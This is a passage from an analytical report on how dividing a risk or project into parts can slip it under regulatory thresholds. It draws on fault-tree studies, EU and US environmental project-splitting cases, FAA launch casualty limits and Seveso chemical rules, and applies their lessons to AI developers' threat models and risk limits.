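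None of these groupings is the one correct way to count risks, but each reduces the analyst's freedom. Grouping by decision probably reduces it most, because companies usually record when they release a model. A limit on the total risk makes the problem much smaller. Someone still has to decide which releases and what period the total covers, but the number of rows the risk is divided into no longer matters.

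### How division changes people's estimates

So far the estimates have not depended on how the analyst divided the list. In practice, dividing a risk can change how large people judge it to be, and the evidence suggests that it often makes the risk seem larger. This would work against a developer that hoped to hide a risk by splitting it.

The classic experiments used fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how people judge the reasons a car might fail to start in *Fault Trees* (1978). Their trees had between four and eight branches, including "battery charge insufficient", "fuel system defective" and "all other problems". In one comparison, experienced mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches. They imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group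 of mechanics saw a tree with three of the branches missing.

If the second group had fully noticed what was missing, they would have moved those cases to "all other problems". Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were "quite insensitive" to what the tree left out. Presenting a branch as two separate branches also made it seem more important. Adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, so splitting a cause into two branches seems to have mattered more than describing it at greater length.

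Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed a general account of such effects, support theory, which holds that "unpacking" an event into its components tends to raise its judged probability. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, describe the same pattern, in which people don't fully transfer the probability of missing branches to "all other". They tested three explanations: people don't think of causes they can't see on the page, the categories are ambiguous, and people trust the tree to be complete.

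These effects could sometimes stop a split from working. In the running example, two of the three biological rows are at 0.09%. If splitting the entry led assessors to raise each estimate by 12%, those two rows would come to about 0.101% and fail. But with 24 equal rows of 0.01%, a row would fail only if assessors overestimated it tenfold, and nothing in these findings suggests an effect that large. The effect would also disappear if the analyst estimated the whole risk first and then divided the number between the rows. The experiments were about cars, which mechanics see every week, so they are only weak evidence about how experts judge catastrophes that have never happened.

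The finding about missing branches is more worrying for AI risk assessment. Readers of a tidy list of threats will probably underestimate the risk from everything that isn't on it, and so may the people who wrote it. This is a good reason to divide threats finely when searching for them, because a route with its own heading is harder to forget. The finding also means that two honest teams could reach different totals because one used a longer list. A higher total from the longer list might mean that the shorter one was incomplete, or that unpacking inflated the estimates. A reviewer would have to check the individual entries to find out which.

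### Categories that are too broad

Refusing to divide a risk can be as misleading as dividing it too finely. If a category is very broad, an assessor may treat reassuring evidence about one route as covering all the others. Suppose a developer runs a careful trial and finds that its model gives novices no useful help with biological weapons. The developer can then drop the 0.06% risk from novices from its estimate, but the other 0.18%, from trained biologists and states, still exceeds the limit. If its report has a single entry for "biological misuse", the developer might describe the whole category as low risk and cite the trial as evidence. Separate entries for the three groups would make the lack of evidence about the other two obvious.

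This mistake is easy to make because developers can't study every route. Koessler and colleagues say that comprehensive threat models are extremely difficult to develop, and that developers may have to begin with a small number of key scenarios. That is reasonable, but the results apply only to those scenarios. Likewise, a safeguard that blocks one step of an attack only protects against routes that need that step. If suppliers refuse to sell the materials, an attacker could still steal them.

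Merging risks into a broad category can also hide an increase if the limit is a percentage. If AI tripled the deaths from a rare kind of attack, from 10 a year to 30, a 5% limit on the increase would catch it. But if the developer put the attack in a category that already causes 10,000 deaths a year, the same 20 extra deaths would be an increase of only 0.2%, which is under the limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms, because the same percentage means many more deaths for a common cause, such as heart attacks, than for a rare one, such as shark attacks. An absolute limit would count the 20 extra deaths the same way in either category.

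Fairness is another reason to assess parts of a risk separately, because a total risk can be acceptable even though a few people bear most of it. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons, and that many regulators limit both the risk to any individual and the risk of an accident that kills many people. These limits don't make it easier to split a risk to stay under a threshold, provided that they apply in addition to a limit on the total.

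### A test for harmless division

As a practical test, dividing a risk is harmless if any reasonable division would lead to the same decision about whether to accept it. A division is reasonable if it covers all the same scenarios, uses the same evidence, and is one that someone could have had a good reason to choose before seeing the estimates. Dividing biological misuse by type of attacker qualifies, but dividing it by hour of the day doesn't, and neither does a division that omits scenarios people would rather not count.

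If the rule is that every row must be below the limit, the test has three possible results:

- If the whole risk is below the limit, every row passes however the analyst divides it, and the division is harmless.
- If one scenario is above the limit on its own and nobody can reasonably divide it further, at least one row fails under every partition, and the division is again harmless.
- If the whole is above the limit but every smallest reasonable piece is below it, the verdict depends on the partition.

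Biological misuse in the running example is the third case, because it fails as one row but passes when split into three. If the developer compared the sum of the rows with the limit, the risk would fail however many rows it had, so dividing it would do no harm.

The test also identifies categories that are too broad. If a developer accepts the risk of "biological misuse" based on a trial with novices, but wouldn't accept a separate entry for trained biologists on the same evidence, its decision depends on having put novices and trained biologists in one category. To detect relocation, the partitions have to include categories that have no risk limit, such as the "user misconduct" entry in the earlier example. Otherwise, the developer could move a risk into a category the test doesn't cover before anyone applied it.

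People will disagree about which ways to divide a risk are reasonable, and nobody can try them all. But a reviewer can check whether the verdict holds under a few obvious alternatives. If even one reasonable alternative reverses it, the original division wasn't harmless.

Capability thresholds have no quantities to add, so the test requires new experiments. To find out whether a verdict depends on assessing biology and cybersecurity separately, someone would have to give the model a task that requires both.

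## What has environmental regulation learned from project splitting?

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of how a proposed project would affect its surroundings. Developers usually have to produce one before the authorities decide whether to permit a large or damaging project. The United States introduced the practice with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, and a 1985 directive brought it to what is now the European Union. Most building work is too minor to need an EIA, so the law requires one only for certain projects, often based on their size. Some developers have responded by dividing large projects into small ones, and courts have spent more than thirty years working out when separate projects should count as one.

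### Why size thresholds invite developers to divide projects

Under the EU directive, some kinds of project always need EIA. The European Commission's *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022) lists, among others, airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres and four-lane roads of at least 10 kilometres. For other kinds, such as urban development, each member state can examine projects case by case or set its own thresholds, a step regulators call screening.

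Suppose a developer wants to build 24 kilometres of four-lane road. If it applies separately for three sections of 8 kilometres, none of them reaches the threshold, and the developer avoids the cost, delay and public consultation that come with an EIA. Reaching this kind of threshold triggers a study but doesn't forbid the project, so a successful split can mean that nobody ever studies the combined effects, whereas an AI developer that splits a threat model has at least estimated the risk of each part.

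A project can also grow past a threshold after it opens. *Examining 'Salami-Slicing' in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Ghirxi, 2023) describes a Dutch rule under which a wind farm with fewer than ten turbines needed no EIA. Once the turbines were running, the operator could get permission for an extension that took the total over the limit. The EU changed its directive in 1997 to cover harmful changes and extensions, but Ghirxi cites research that found weak enforcement, particularly in the UK.

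Legislators keep thresholds because they are quick, simple and consistent. Case-by-case screening can account for a fragile site, but it is slower and gives officials more room to yield to political or financial pressure. A recognised drawback of thresholds is that projects cluster just below them. For example, British solar farms above 50 megawatts used to need consent under a national planning regime that developers considered too expensive for medium-sized projects. Solar Power Portal's *Infrastructure Planning Order puts legislation in place for higher solar NSIP threshold* describes a "planning dead zone" between 50 and 150 megawatts, and the government raised the threshold to 100 megawatts at the end of 2025. That threshold determined who gave consent, not whether a project needed an EIA, but it created a similar incentive to stay just below it.

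A cluster below a threshold doesn't prove that anyone split a project. Some developers may have just built smaller solar farms. Ghirxi cites a Danish study of 98 screenings in which developers had changed about 45% of the projects before or during screening, for example by making them smaller, moving them or using different technology. Many of those changes probably reduced environmental damage, which is what the law is for. To tell a smaller project from a split one, a regulator has to look at what else the developer is building nearby.

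### How and why developers split projects

In 2009, the European Commission distinguished four forms of splitting, which Ghirxi summarises. A developer can apply separately for neighbouring plots of land. Closely linked owners can each apply for part of one scheme. A developer can start below the threshold and extend the project later, or break one substantial modification into several small ones.

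*Project splitting in environmental impact assessment* (Enríquez de Salamanca, 2016) argues that avoiding an EIA is only part of the problem, because developers split projects in different ways and for different reasons. The parts may be alike, such as successive lengths of road, or different, such as a wind farm and its power line to the grid. Splitting a project into different kinds of parts is somewhat like relocation, because the law may list each part under its own heading. A Spanish regional court held that wind farms and power lines don't need separate assessments merely because they have separate headings in the EIA law. *SEA and EIA* (Enríquez-de-Salamanca, 2023) describes a closer parallel in Spain, where the kind of assessment a planning document receives can depend on its name rather than its character.

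The Spanish cases in the 2016 paper show that the motives for splitting vary. In a motorway case, the court accepted that the authorities had divided the work because of budgets and priorities. In another case, a regional court found that the terrain explained why a wind project had five parts, each with its own access road and power line. Administrative boundaries caused other splits, although the Supreme Court ruled that crossing a regional border did not make a wind farm two projects. In a case about a power substation, the same court said that developers sometimes have to divide a project because of its size or cost. It said the most important question was whether the division was artificial and meant to avoid conditions, or reflected planning in stages.

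Enríquez de Salamanca claims that project splitting is "a much more common practice than generally accepted". His evidence includes 24 rulings, which Ghirxi reproduces in a table. Five are from the European Court of Justice and 19 from Spanish courts, and 12 of the Spanish ones concern wind farms. But the judges found nothing improper in at least eight of the Spanish cases. Ghirxi also reports that most EU member states had recorded cases of splitting by 2009. Malta had recorded none, but Ghirxi lists seven alleged cases there since then, mostly from press reports and objectors.

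Court cases include only the splits that somebody noticed and could afford to challenge, so the true number is probably higher. How much higher is unknown. Nobody seems to have counted split projects directly, since that would require agreement on which projects belong together, which is usually the point in dispute. Newer statistics don't show how common splitting is either. Debono reports in *Fewer EIAs, more screenings* that Malta's environment authority requested 47 EIAs between 2016 and 2019 but only 17 between 2020 and 2024. However, new rules took effect in 2018 and the authority began to rely more on screening, so the fall is weak evidence of splitting.

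Enríquez de Salamanca recommends specific legal bans on project splitting, case-by-case screening in place of thresholds, and more involvement by the authority that approves the project. He also recommends compulsory scoping, in which the authority decides at the outset what the study must cover, and stronger assessment of whole plans and programmes. Some countries had already adopted narrower measures. Austria counts changes approved in the previous five years, Sweden treats different developers as one, and Germany combines projects that share a site, common facilities or a comparable purpose. *Multi-project environmental impact assessment* (2018) draws on offshore oil and gas development in Brazil to propose a single study for several related projects, which it argues can be more effective and faster.

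### What the European Court of Justice decided

In Commission v Ireland (1999), the Court considered Irish thresholds for planting forests and extracting peat. The thresholds depended only on size, so a small project on a sensitive site would escape assessment. They also didn't account for the combined effect of several projects, so different developers could plant forests next to each other without an EIA as long as each stayed below 70 hectares. Ireland didn't dispute that no peat extraction project had ever been assessed, even though the industry had become mechanised and was steadily destroying bogs.

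The Court held that a country may set thresholds but must make sure that developers can't defeat the law's purpose by splitting projects. The forestry example goes further than splitting, because the landowners might never have had a common plan, but the environmental loss would be the same whether or not they had one. Ireland has since added case-by-case examination to its system, and Fieldfisher Ireland's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria in Respect of Projects* (2025) reviewed the country's thresholds again.

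In 2008, the Court applied the same principle to a more obvious division. Madrid's city government was rebuilding almost all of an urban ring road. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the city had split the work into 15 sub-projects and considered separately whether each one needed an EIA. The Court held that splitting the scheme couldn't exempt it from assessment. The ruling set a precedent, but Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* points out that it was of little use for this road, which was almost complete.

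In another case, a national border divided the project without anyone choosing to split it. A power line between Italy and Austria had about 41 kilometres in Italy and 7.4 in Austria, where the threshold was 15. IEMA's *Where does the project end* explains that the Austrian authority decided its section needed no EIA. The Court ruled in 2009 that the authorities should have considered the whole line. The boundary between a company's biology and cyber teams might divide a threat much as the border divided the power line.

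Regione Puglia (2022) shows that splitting can also be lawful. Italy limited each permit for oil and gas exploration to 750 square kilometres. Global Petroleum, an Australian company, applied for four permits for adjoining areas off the coast of Puglia, each just under the limit. Stangl's *'Salami Slicing' of Exploration Projects is not contrary to the Hydrocarbons Directive* explains that splitting a large project in this way doesn't in itself breach the EU's Hydrocarbons Directive, which leaves member states considerable discretion. Stangl adds that Europe's climate targets might justify stricter rules.

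The Court's conditions were that the permits let the company explore in a way that made technical and economic sense, and that the environmental assessment examine the cumulative effect of all the projects for which the company had applied. Both Regione Puglia and Commission v Ireland therefore require somebody to consider combined effects. The 750-square-kilometre cap in Regione Puglia limited the size of each permit and had a different purpose, so a company could hold several permits without escaping environmental review.

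### When are two developments one project?

English courts treat a development as part of a larger project if it is in reality an integral part of "an inevitably more substantial development". The phrase comes from a 1991 case that the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds brought against Swale Borough Council. Lawrence's *When two become one* describes how the High Court developed the idea in Wingfield (2019), a challenge to a plan for up to 370 homes beside another approved development. The court considered whether the sites had a common owner or promoter, whether the council had decided the applications together, whether one part could function without the other, and whether each was justified on its own merits. It concluded that they were two projects. It also left the decision largely to the planning authority, so a challenger has to show that the authority acted irrationally or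 made another legal error.

A **functional link** between two developments is strong evidence that they belong together, but it can be hard to decide which links count. Spanish regional courts once treated several groups of turbines as one wind farm because they shared one transformer station. A Galician court later treated three wind farms as one solely because they shared infrastructure and power lines. According to Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2025), a law firm, the Spanish Supreme Court rejected that reasoning because the Galician court hadn't considered the other circumstances or whether the separation had made the environmental assessment worse. Osborne Clarke's *The Supreme Court establishes case law on the environmental assessment* (2026) reports a second ruling, in May 2026, that sharing facilities isn't enough by itself. If it were, developers would have a reason to build a separate power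 line for every wind farm, which could do more damage than sharing one.

The test of **independent usefulness** is harder to apply than it sounds. Brodies, another law firm, describes an English "bridge to nowhere" meant to open up land beyond a railway for housing. It had no connecting roads on either side and was of no use by itself. The planning authority and the High Court still thought it could count as a standalone project, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. In a case from Llandaff, a court decided that a waste-water pumping station wasn't an integral part of a large housing development because it would serve other developments too. On that reasoning, a developer could make a facility legally separate by building it larger than the housing needs. The test is even harder to apply to a long road, because each section may be useful to local drivers even if nobody builds the rest.

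**Common ownership** is easy to check but can be misleading. For a development of 165 apartments in Qala, Malta, different people submitted four applications. Ghirxi cites news reports that the applicants all had links to the developer, who advertised the apartments as one project. Checking only the names on the applications would have suggested four separate projects. Conversely, one company may own two neighbouring sites and have unrelated plans for each.

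A leading American case on **timing** is Laurel Heights (1988). The University of California wanted to move research laboratories into a building in San Francisco. Only about 100,000 of the building's 354,000 square feet were available at first, because a state agency was renting most of the rest. The university expected to take over the whole building later, but its environmental report covered only the first stage. The California Supreme Court found the report inadequate. Under the court's test, a report must cover a future expansion if the expansion is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the initial project and will probably change the project's scope, nature or environmental effects. This requirement applied whether or not the university had formally approved the expansion.

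The test is harder to apply when later plans are vague. Brodies describes a British case in which the court allowed the government to approve two offshore wind farms without assessing the cumulative effects of a possible substation extension, because there was too little reliable information about the extension. This seems reasonable, since nobody can assess a plan without enough detail, but it gives developers a reason to leave later stages undefined.

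**Place** is no more reliable for deciding whether developments are one project. Burridge v Breckland (2013) concerned a biomass plant and a heat and power plant about a kilometre apart, with an underground gas pipe planned between them. Estates Gazette's *Environmental impact assessment and artificial project splitting* reports that the English Court of Appeal treated them as a single project. The two housing sites in Wingfield were adjacent but counted as separate projects.

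An authority weighs these factors as evidence, and none is decisive. *Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic* (Pouikli and Tsakalogianni, 2022) draws criteria from EU and Greek cases and proposes using them as rebuttable presumptions. If a project met the criteria, an authority would assume that it had been split unless the developer showed otherwise. This seems sensible because the developer knows far more about its own plans than anyone else.

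Intent matters more when a regulator wants to punish someone. Chilean law specifically bans splitting, and the environmental enforcement agency, the Superintendencia del Medio Ambiente, has accused the developers of the Cabo Leones wind and transmission project of dividing it to change how it entered the assessment system. The alleged parts included three wind farms and two power lines, and all but one went through a simpler declaration instead of a full study. *Project piecemealting*, an article on Chilean law, argues that splitting should be proved on the balance of probabilities. It reserves the term for cases that could lead to punishment, but argues that the assessment agency can check the objective signs beforehand. An authority can therefore ask for a joint study without accusing anyone.

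### Combined effects when the projects stay separate

Even if two projects count as separate, the developer of one may have to consider their combined effects. Lawrence notes that this is generally narrower than assessing them as a single project. It also depends on someone deciding that an assessment is needed and choosing a sensible comparison.

The second difficulty arose when Andrew Boswell challenged the British government's approval of three road schemes because the government hadn't compared their combined carbon emissions, along with those of other local schemes, with the national carbon budget. Brodies reports that the court found it logically coherent to assess each scheme individually against that budget, and that scientific guidance advised against combining them. Carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so there is no obvious local group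 of roads to add together. But the emissions from almost any single road will look negligible beside those of a whole country, so something other than these assessments has to keep the total within the budget.

### How far should a review extend?

Regulations issued in 1978 by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, explicitly barred US federal agencies from making an action's effects seem insignificant by breaking it into small parts. Agencies also had to consider closely connected actions in the same study. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Council to propose rescinding its regulations, and their removal took effect that April. The underlying statute still applies, and agencies now have their own procedures. Earlier court decisions against splitting also remain, but many relied partly on the old regulations, so it is less certain how much protection they offer.

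The Supreme Court narrowed review in a different way in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County (May 2025). The case concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal Surface Transportation Board for saying too little about additional drilling in the basin and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, holding that the Board didn't have to study the effects of separate projects, even if the railway would foreseeably lead to those projects. It also held that judges should give agencies substantial deference on how far a study needs to go.

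Other companies would drill and refine the oil, and the Board had no authority over either activity, so this wasn't a case of a developer splitting its own project. In Laurel Heights, by contrast, the same university controlled both stages. Still, courts that defer to agencies on where a project ends may find it harder to correct an agency that has divided a project too finely.

A reasonable argument for narrow review is that a study following every consequence of a railway could become very long and still be mostly guesswork. Opponents can also use any omission to delay a project in court, and the delay harms the environment if the project is a wind farm. A Spanish regional court similarly warned that treating every wind farm in a province as one project would be disproportionate. European politicians also want faster approvals. Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026) describe proposed EU environmental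 reforms that are part of a strategy to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. Resources for the Future's *How Long Does It Take?* describes US emergency procedures that would limit environmental reviews of some energy projects to about 14 or 28 days, depending on the type of review. The procedures exclude solar and wind projects.

The case against narrow review is that a study should inform a decision before anyone makes it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that federal review lets the public comment on consequences that agencies would otherwise overlook. If each agency studies only the part it approves, the combined consequences may not appear in any study. Narrow review is much easier to defend when another authority will assess the excluded activity and someone is responsible for the total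 than when one developer controls all the parts and has chosen to seek approval for them separately.

### What carries over to AI threats

Splitting is easier to see in projects than in threat models because projects have physical boundaries. A member of the public can check on a map whether three road sections join up, or visit two wind farms to see whether they share a power line. A threat model such as "biological misuse by novices" has no location or owner, and its boundary is only a description in the AI developer's documents, which the developer can rewrite. Ownership and place therefore have no useful equivalent for threats, but timing does, because AI models have release dates.

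The functional-link test would group too much together. Every threat in the running example depends on the same AI model, so biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control would all become a single threat. Like grouping by decision, this suits deciding whether to release the model but helps little in deciding which threats to estimate together. Linking only threats that share a particular ability or safeguard would distinguish between them better.

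The independent usefulness test would group too few threats together. Its nearest equivalent for threats, which have no purpose, is whether one could occur without the other. A state could carry out a biological attack whether or not any novice did. The three biological entries in the running example would therefore count as separate threats, and the split that let them pass would be allowed.

The duty to consider cumulative effects fits AI risks better because it applies however many projects there are. In Regione Puglia, the company could have four permits, but the authorities still had to examine their effects together. Environmental law usually requires only that someone study the combined effects, and doesn't limit them. Rules for hazardous substances go further by adding up the quantities on a site. An AI developer that only had to study its total risk could describe it carefully and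 still accept too much.

Environmental law also has someone other than the developer decide what counts as a project, and lets outsiders challenge the decision. Much of the case law comes from challenges by environmental groups and neighbours. Without a similar outside check, an AI developer could adopt every test described here and still be the only one deciding whether its threat models should be assessed together. The check also has to come early. Madrid's ring road was nearly finished when the Court ruled, and an AI developer can't take back copies of a model once it has published the parameters.

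## How do safety-critical industries stop a hazard from being divided below its limit?

Safety regulators often set numerical limits for operators, whereas environmental law usually decides only whether someone must study a project. Under a numerical limit, the way an analyst divides a hazard can change how much risk people face. Some industries add hazards together before comparing them with the limit. Others set each hazard's limit by assuming how many hazards there will be, or only warn analysts against dividing them too finely.

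### Three rocket hazards under one limit

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial space launches and limits their expected casualties, the average number of members of the public whom a launch would kill or seriously injure. A limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ allows an average of one casualty per 10,000 launches. The main hazards are falling debris, toxic propellant, and the pressure wave from an explosion, which can shatter distant windows.

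For rockets that fly only once, the FAA used to apply a separate limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ to each of these hazards. The agency explained how this came about in the Federal Register (2014). In 1999 it borrowed the figure from the US Air Force and applied it only to debris. It then proposed the same limit for all three hazards combined, but commenters objected that this was too strict. The FAA thought a single total would be ideal, but it had no historical data to justify a higher one, so in 2006 it gave each hazard its own limit. Each limit was still 30 × 10⁻⁶, but the three hazards together could reach 90 × 10⁻⁶, three times the total in the earlier proposal.

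Under the separate limits, a rocket with a risk of 30 × 10⁻⁶ from each of three hazards, or 90 × 10⁻⁶ in total, could fly, but a rocket with a debris risk of 31 × 10⁻⁶ and no other risk could not. The FAA concluded that a collective limit should depend on how many people a launch could seriously injure, regardless of which hazard causes the injuries.

The hazards were hard to add together because analysts made different cautious assumptions for each. For a pressure wave, they would assume that everyone was indoors and exposed to flying glass. For a toxic release, they would assume that at least some people were outdoors. The sum could therefore count the same person as both indoors and outdoors. The hazards also injure people in different ways, so it was unclear whether the casualties were comparable.

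The FAA eventually found workable answers to both problems. It counts only injuries of level 3 ("serious") or higher on a six-level medical scale, so a casualty means much the same thing for every hazard. It also encouraged operators to use realistic assumptions about where people are, and noted that conditions that increase one hazard usually reduce another. For a SpaceX launch in 2012, the debris estimate was between 98 and 121 × 10⁻⁶, the toxic estimate was below 10 × 10⁻⁶ and the blast estimate was essentially zero, so adding them could hardly distort the result.

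The Air Force and NASA both moved to a combined limit of 100 × 10⁻⁶ in 2010. The Air Force made the change after more than 5,000 launches under the old standard. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) followed, replacing separate limits for three hazards with a single combined limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴. An operator now gains nothing by dividing debris into "engine debris" and "fuel tank debris", because both count towards the same total.

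The drawback of the change is that debris alone can now use the whole allowance, more than three times what the old rule permitted for that hazard. A combined limit doesn't protect against one hazard becoming unusually large, so a regulator concerned about a particular hazard also has to keep a separate, lower limit for it.

### Why a total of 149 passes a limit of 100

The FAA deliberately wrote its limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ (100 × 10⁻⁶) with only one significant digit. Under the 2016 rule, an operator estimates the risk from each hazard, adds the results, removes any known double counting and then rounds. In the agency's own example, a launch has a debris risk of 90 × 10⁻⁶, a toxic risk of 9 × 10⁻⁶ and a blast risk of 50 × 10⁻⁶. The total is 149 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.49 × 10⁻⁴, which rounds down to 1 × 10⁻⁴ and passes. A total of 151 × 10⁻⁶ rounds up to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and fails.

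ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, objected that this effectively raised the limit to 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the difference between 100 and 149 was meaningless because nobody can estimate a rocket's chance of failure that precisely. The Delta II had failed nine times in 227 launches, a long record for the industry, yet valid methods gave failure probabilities from under 2% to over 4% for its next flight. For a new rocket that has succeeded on its first two flights, one standard method gives a 28% chance of failure, and there is about a 20% chance that the true figure is at least twice as high.

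This evidence supports the FAA's claim about precision, but it doesn't explain why operators should get the benefit of the doubt. ACTA suggested a limit of 9 × 10⁻⁵, which would have made the effective cut-off 95 × 10⁻⁶. The FAA answered that this would still imply more precision than the estimates have, but any cut-off has that problem, including the FAA's own, which falls between 149 × 10⁻⁶ and 151 × 10⁻⁶.

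Rounding only once, after adding the hazards' risks, matters more for preventing splitting. The extra allowance is then at most about 49 × 10⁻⁶, however many hazards are on the list. If operators could round each hazard's risk down before adding, a longer list would give them a larger extra allowance.

### Why launch and reentry have separate limits

Some spacecraft return to Earth, so their missions can endanger people during both launch and reentry. The FAA originally set one limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for the combined debris risk. It rejected separate limits for the two phases because they would have allowed a total of 60 × 10⁻⁶.

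In 2010, SpaceX planned to launch a capsule into orbit and bring it back. The mission's total risk was 47 × 10⁻⁶, above this rule's limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶, but the launch and the reentry were each below it. The FAA granted a waiver on the grounds that they were separate events, and in 2016 it extended this separation to all missions that reach orbit and return. These missions now have a limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for launch and another 1 × 10⁻⁴ for reentry.

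Assessing launch and reentry separately looks like splitting, because a mission that fails as one entry can pass as two. The FAA defended it mainly on the grounds that the operator makes a real decision between the two phases, checking the capsule's systems in orbit before deciding whether to bring it down. The operator might not choose the reentry path until then, and a different company may be responsible for the return. The two phases also tend to endanger different people, since a launch mostly threatens those near the site or under the flight path, while reentry spreads the risk over a much wider area.

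Another reason for a separate reentry limit was that a combined estimate makes reentry look safer when the launch is likely to fail, because a capsule that never reaches orbit can't come back. If one launch in four fails, the average reentry risk per planned mission is three quarters of the risk from an actual reentry. A separate limit avoids this underestimate, because the operator has to assume that the launch succeeded.

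The FAA kept a single risk limit covering both launch and reentry for suborbital flights, which go up and come straight down. Sierra Nevada, a spacecraft company, wanted a separate limit for each phase, arguing that each needs its own operational decisions. XCOR, which was developing suborbital vehicles, disagreed, saying that reentry is physically inevitable, that it typically follows launch by about four minutes, and that nothing happens between the two phases that could change the outcome. The FAA agreed with XCOR.

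The distinction is sensible because an operator that launches a suborbital vehicle has already accepted the risk of its return. But a second decision justifies only a second assessment with the latest information about the spacecraft, not twice the risk to the public. The FAA argued that separate limits were fairer between missions. Under the old rule, a rocket carrying a capsule had to meet a stricter launch standard than the same rocket carrying a satellite, because the operator had to reserve part of the risk allowance for the capsule's return.

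The boundary can matter a lot to an operator. According to an FAA notice, SpaceX asked in April 2024 for a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the first launches of its Starship rocket on an unusual "near-orbital" path. An orbital mission gets the same total from its two separate limits.

### What the launch limits leave out

ACTA also noticed a gap between the two limits. If a capsule fails its health check and the operator can't repair it, the operator never orders a reentry. The capsule stays in orbit until it drifts down by itself, and may hit someone. This risk counts towards neither limit, because the launch limit only covers the flight up to orbit and the reentry limit only covers a deliberate return. The FAA agreed, but said that the law only lets it license intentional reentries.

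Spent rocket stages raise a similar difficulty. Under the present rules, an operator that deliberately brings a stage down must either meet the reentry limits or aim for a broad area of ocean. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee (2026), an industry and government group that advises the FAA, says that operators have responded by leaving stages in orbit, at least on early flights, while the agency reviews their plans. The committee wants looser rules and includes companies that would benefit, so its account calls for some caution. The incentive is still plausible, because a limit on controlled returns gives operators a reason to let stages fall uncontrolled, which moves the risk into a category with no casualty limit.

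All US licensing now takes place under a newer rule, Part 450, as FAA (2026) announced in March. As of August 2026, *Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, keeps separate limits of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for launch and reentry, and a single limit for suborbital flights. The 1 × 10⁻⁴ figure still has only one significant digit, though the section itself gives no rounding rule. Reentry estimates now have to include blast as well as debris and toxic release.

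Besides the collective limit, the FAA limits the risk to any one person to one in a million. For rockets that fly only once, the older rule applied this limit to each of three hazards separately, so one person could face a total risk of three in a million. ACTA criticised this in its comments on the FAA's 2014 proposal, and Part 450 now applies the limit to the three hazards combined. The FAA decides case by case whether to accept any other hazard.

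A limit on total risk still depends on who and what it counts. The public limit doesn't cover people in aircraft, who have separate protection, or staff of neighbouring launch operations, who have a looser limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Scope can also be widened. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee complains that Part 450 added ships outside the launch and landing areas without raising the limits. More risk therefore counts towards the same limits, and the committee says that some previously legal flights may no longer qualify. A regulator that sets a limit on total risk should expect arguments about what the total includes instead of how to divide it.

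The FAA's limit also covers one flight at a time. Walsh reports in *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* that the agency authorised 204 operations in fiscal 2025 and forecasts up to 507 a year by 2036. If every operation were at the limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties, the annual total would rise from about 0.02 to 0.05 without any operator breaking the limit. The FAA suggested to the committee that the whole industry could share an annual risk budget, divided among missions according to capability, such as how much each can carry to orbit. Some members were intrigued, but the committee didn't agree on any approach.

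### A limit that ignores how likely the failure is

Part 450 also protects against rare disasters. An operator can meet this requirement by showing that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 1 × 10⁻³ conditional expected casualties. This measure is the average number of people hurt if the failure happens, regardless of how likely the failure is.

Suppose a failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would injure 0.01 people on average if it did. It adds only 1 × 10⁻⁵ to the launch's expected casualties, a tenth of the collective limit, but its conditional expected casualties are 0.01, ten times the conditional limit. An analyst could divide it into ten failures, according to which valve sticks, each with a tenth of the probability. Each would still injure 0.01 people on average if it happened, so all ten would exceed the conditional limit. If some were less harmful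 than average, others would have to be more harmful, so at least one would still exceed it.

This defence against splitting is strong but can be very demanding. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee says that reentry vehicles often can't meet the limit because they must fly over populated land, and that making them more reliable doesn't help. Operators can instead provide a system for aborting the flight or prove that the vehicle is reliable enough, but the committee argues that neither is practical for reentry. Aborting may only scatter debris, and FAA guidance suggests that one way of proving reliability would take about 87,000 flights without a failure. The FAA had licensed 54 reentries when the committee wrote its report.

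The committee wants to replace the numerical limit with a requirement to show that disasters are "extremely remote". That would help operators of reliable vehicles, but it would also make probability matter again. If operators could meet the requirement for each failure separately, they could make a failure more remote by describing it more narrowly.

### Chemical sites add fractions

The FAA can add its hazards together because it measures all of them in casualties. European chemical regulators can't simply add tonnes, since a tonne of one substance can be far more dangerous than a tonne of another. The Seveso III Directive of 2012 therefore expresses each quantity as a fraction of that substance's threshold, so that the fractions can be added.

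The directive sets two thresholds for each substance or class of substances. A site that reaches the lower one must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. A site that reaches the upper one must also produce a safety report and emergency plans. If a site holds several substances, the operator divides the quantity of each, *q*, by its threshold, *Q*, and adds the results:

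*q*₁/*Q*₁ + *q*₂/*Q*₂ + … ≥ 1

If the sum is 1 or more, the site has reached that tier, even if no single substance has.

Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of ammonia. The lower thresholds are 10 and 50 tonnes, so each substance is at 0.6 of its threshold and wouldn't trigger the lower-tier duties by itself. But the two fractions add up to 1.2, which is above 1, so those duties apply. The upper thresholds are 25 and 200 tonnes, which makes the sum 6/25 + 30/200, or 0.39, so the site doesn't have to meet the stricter duties.

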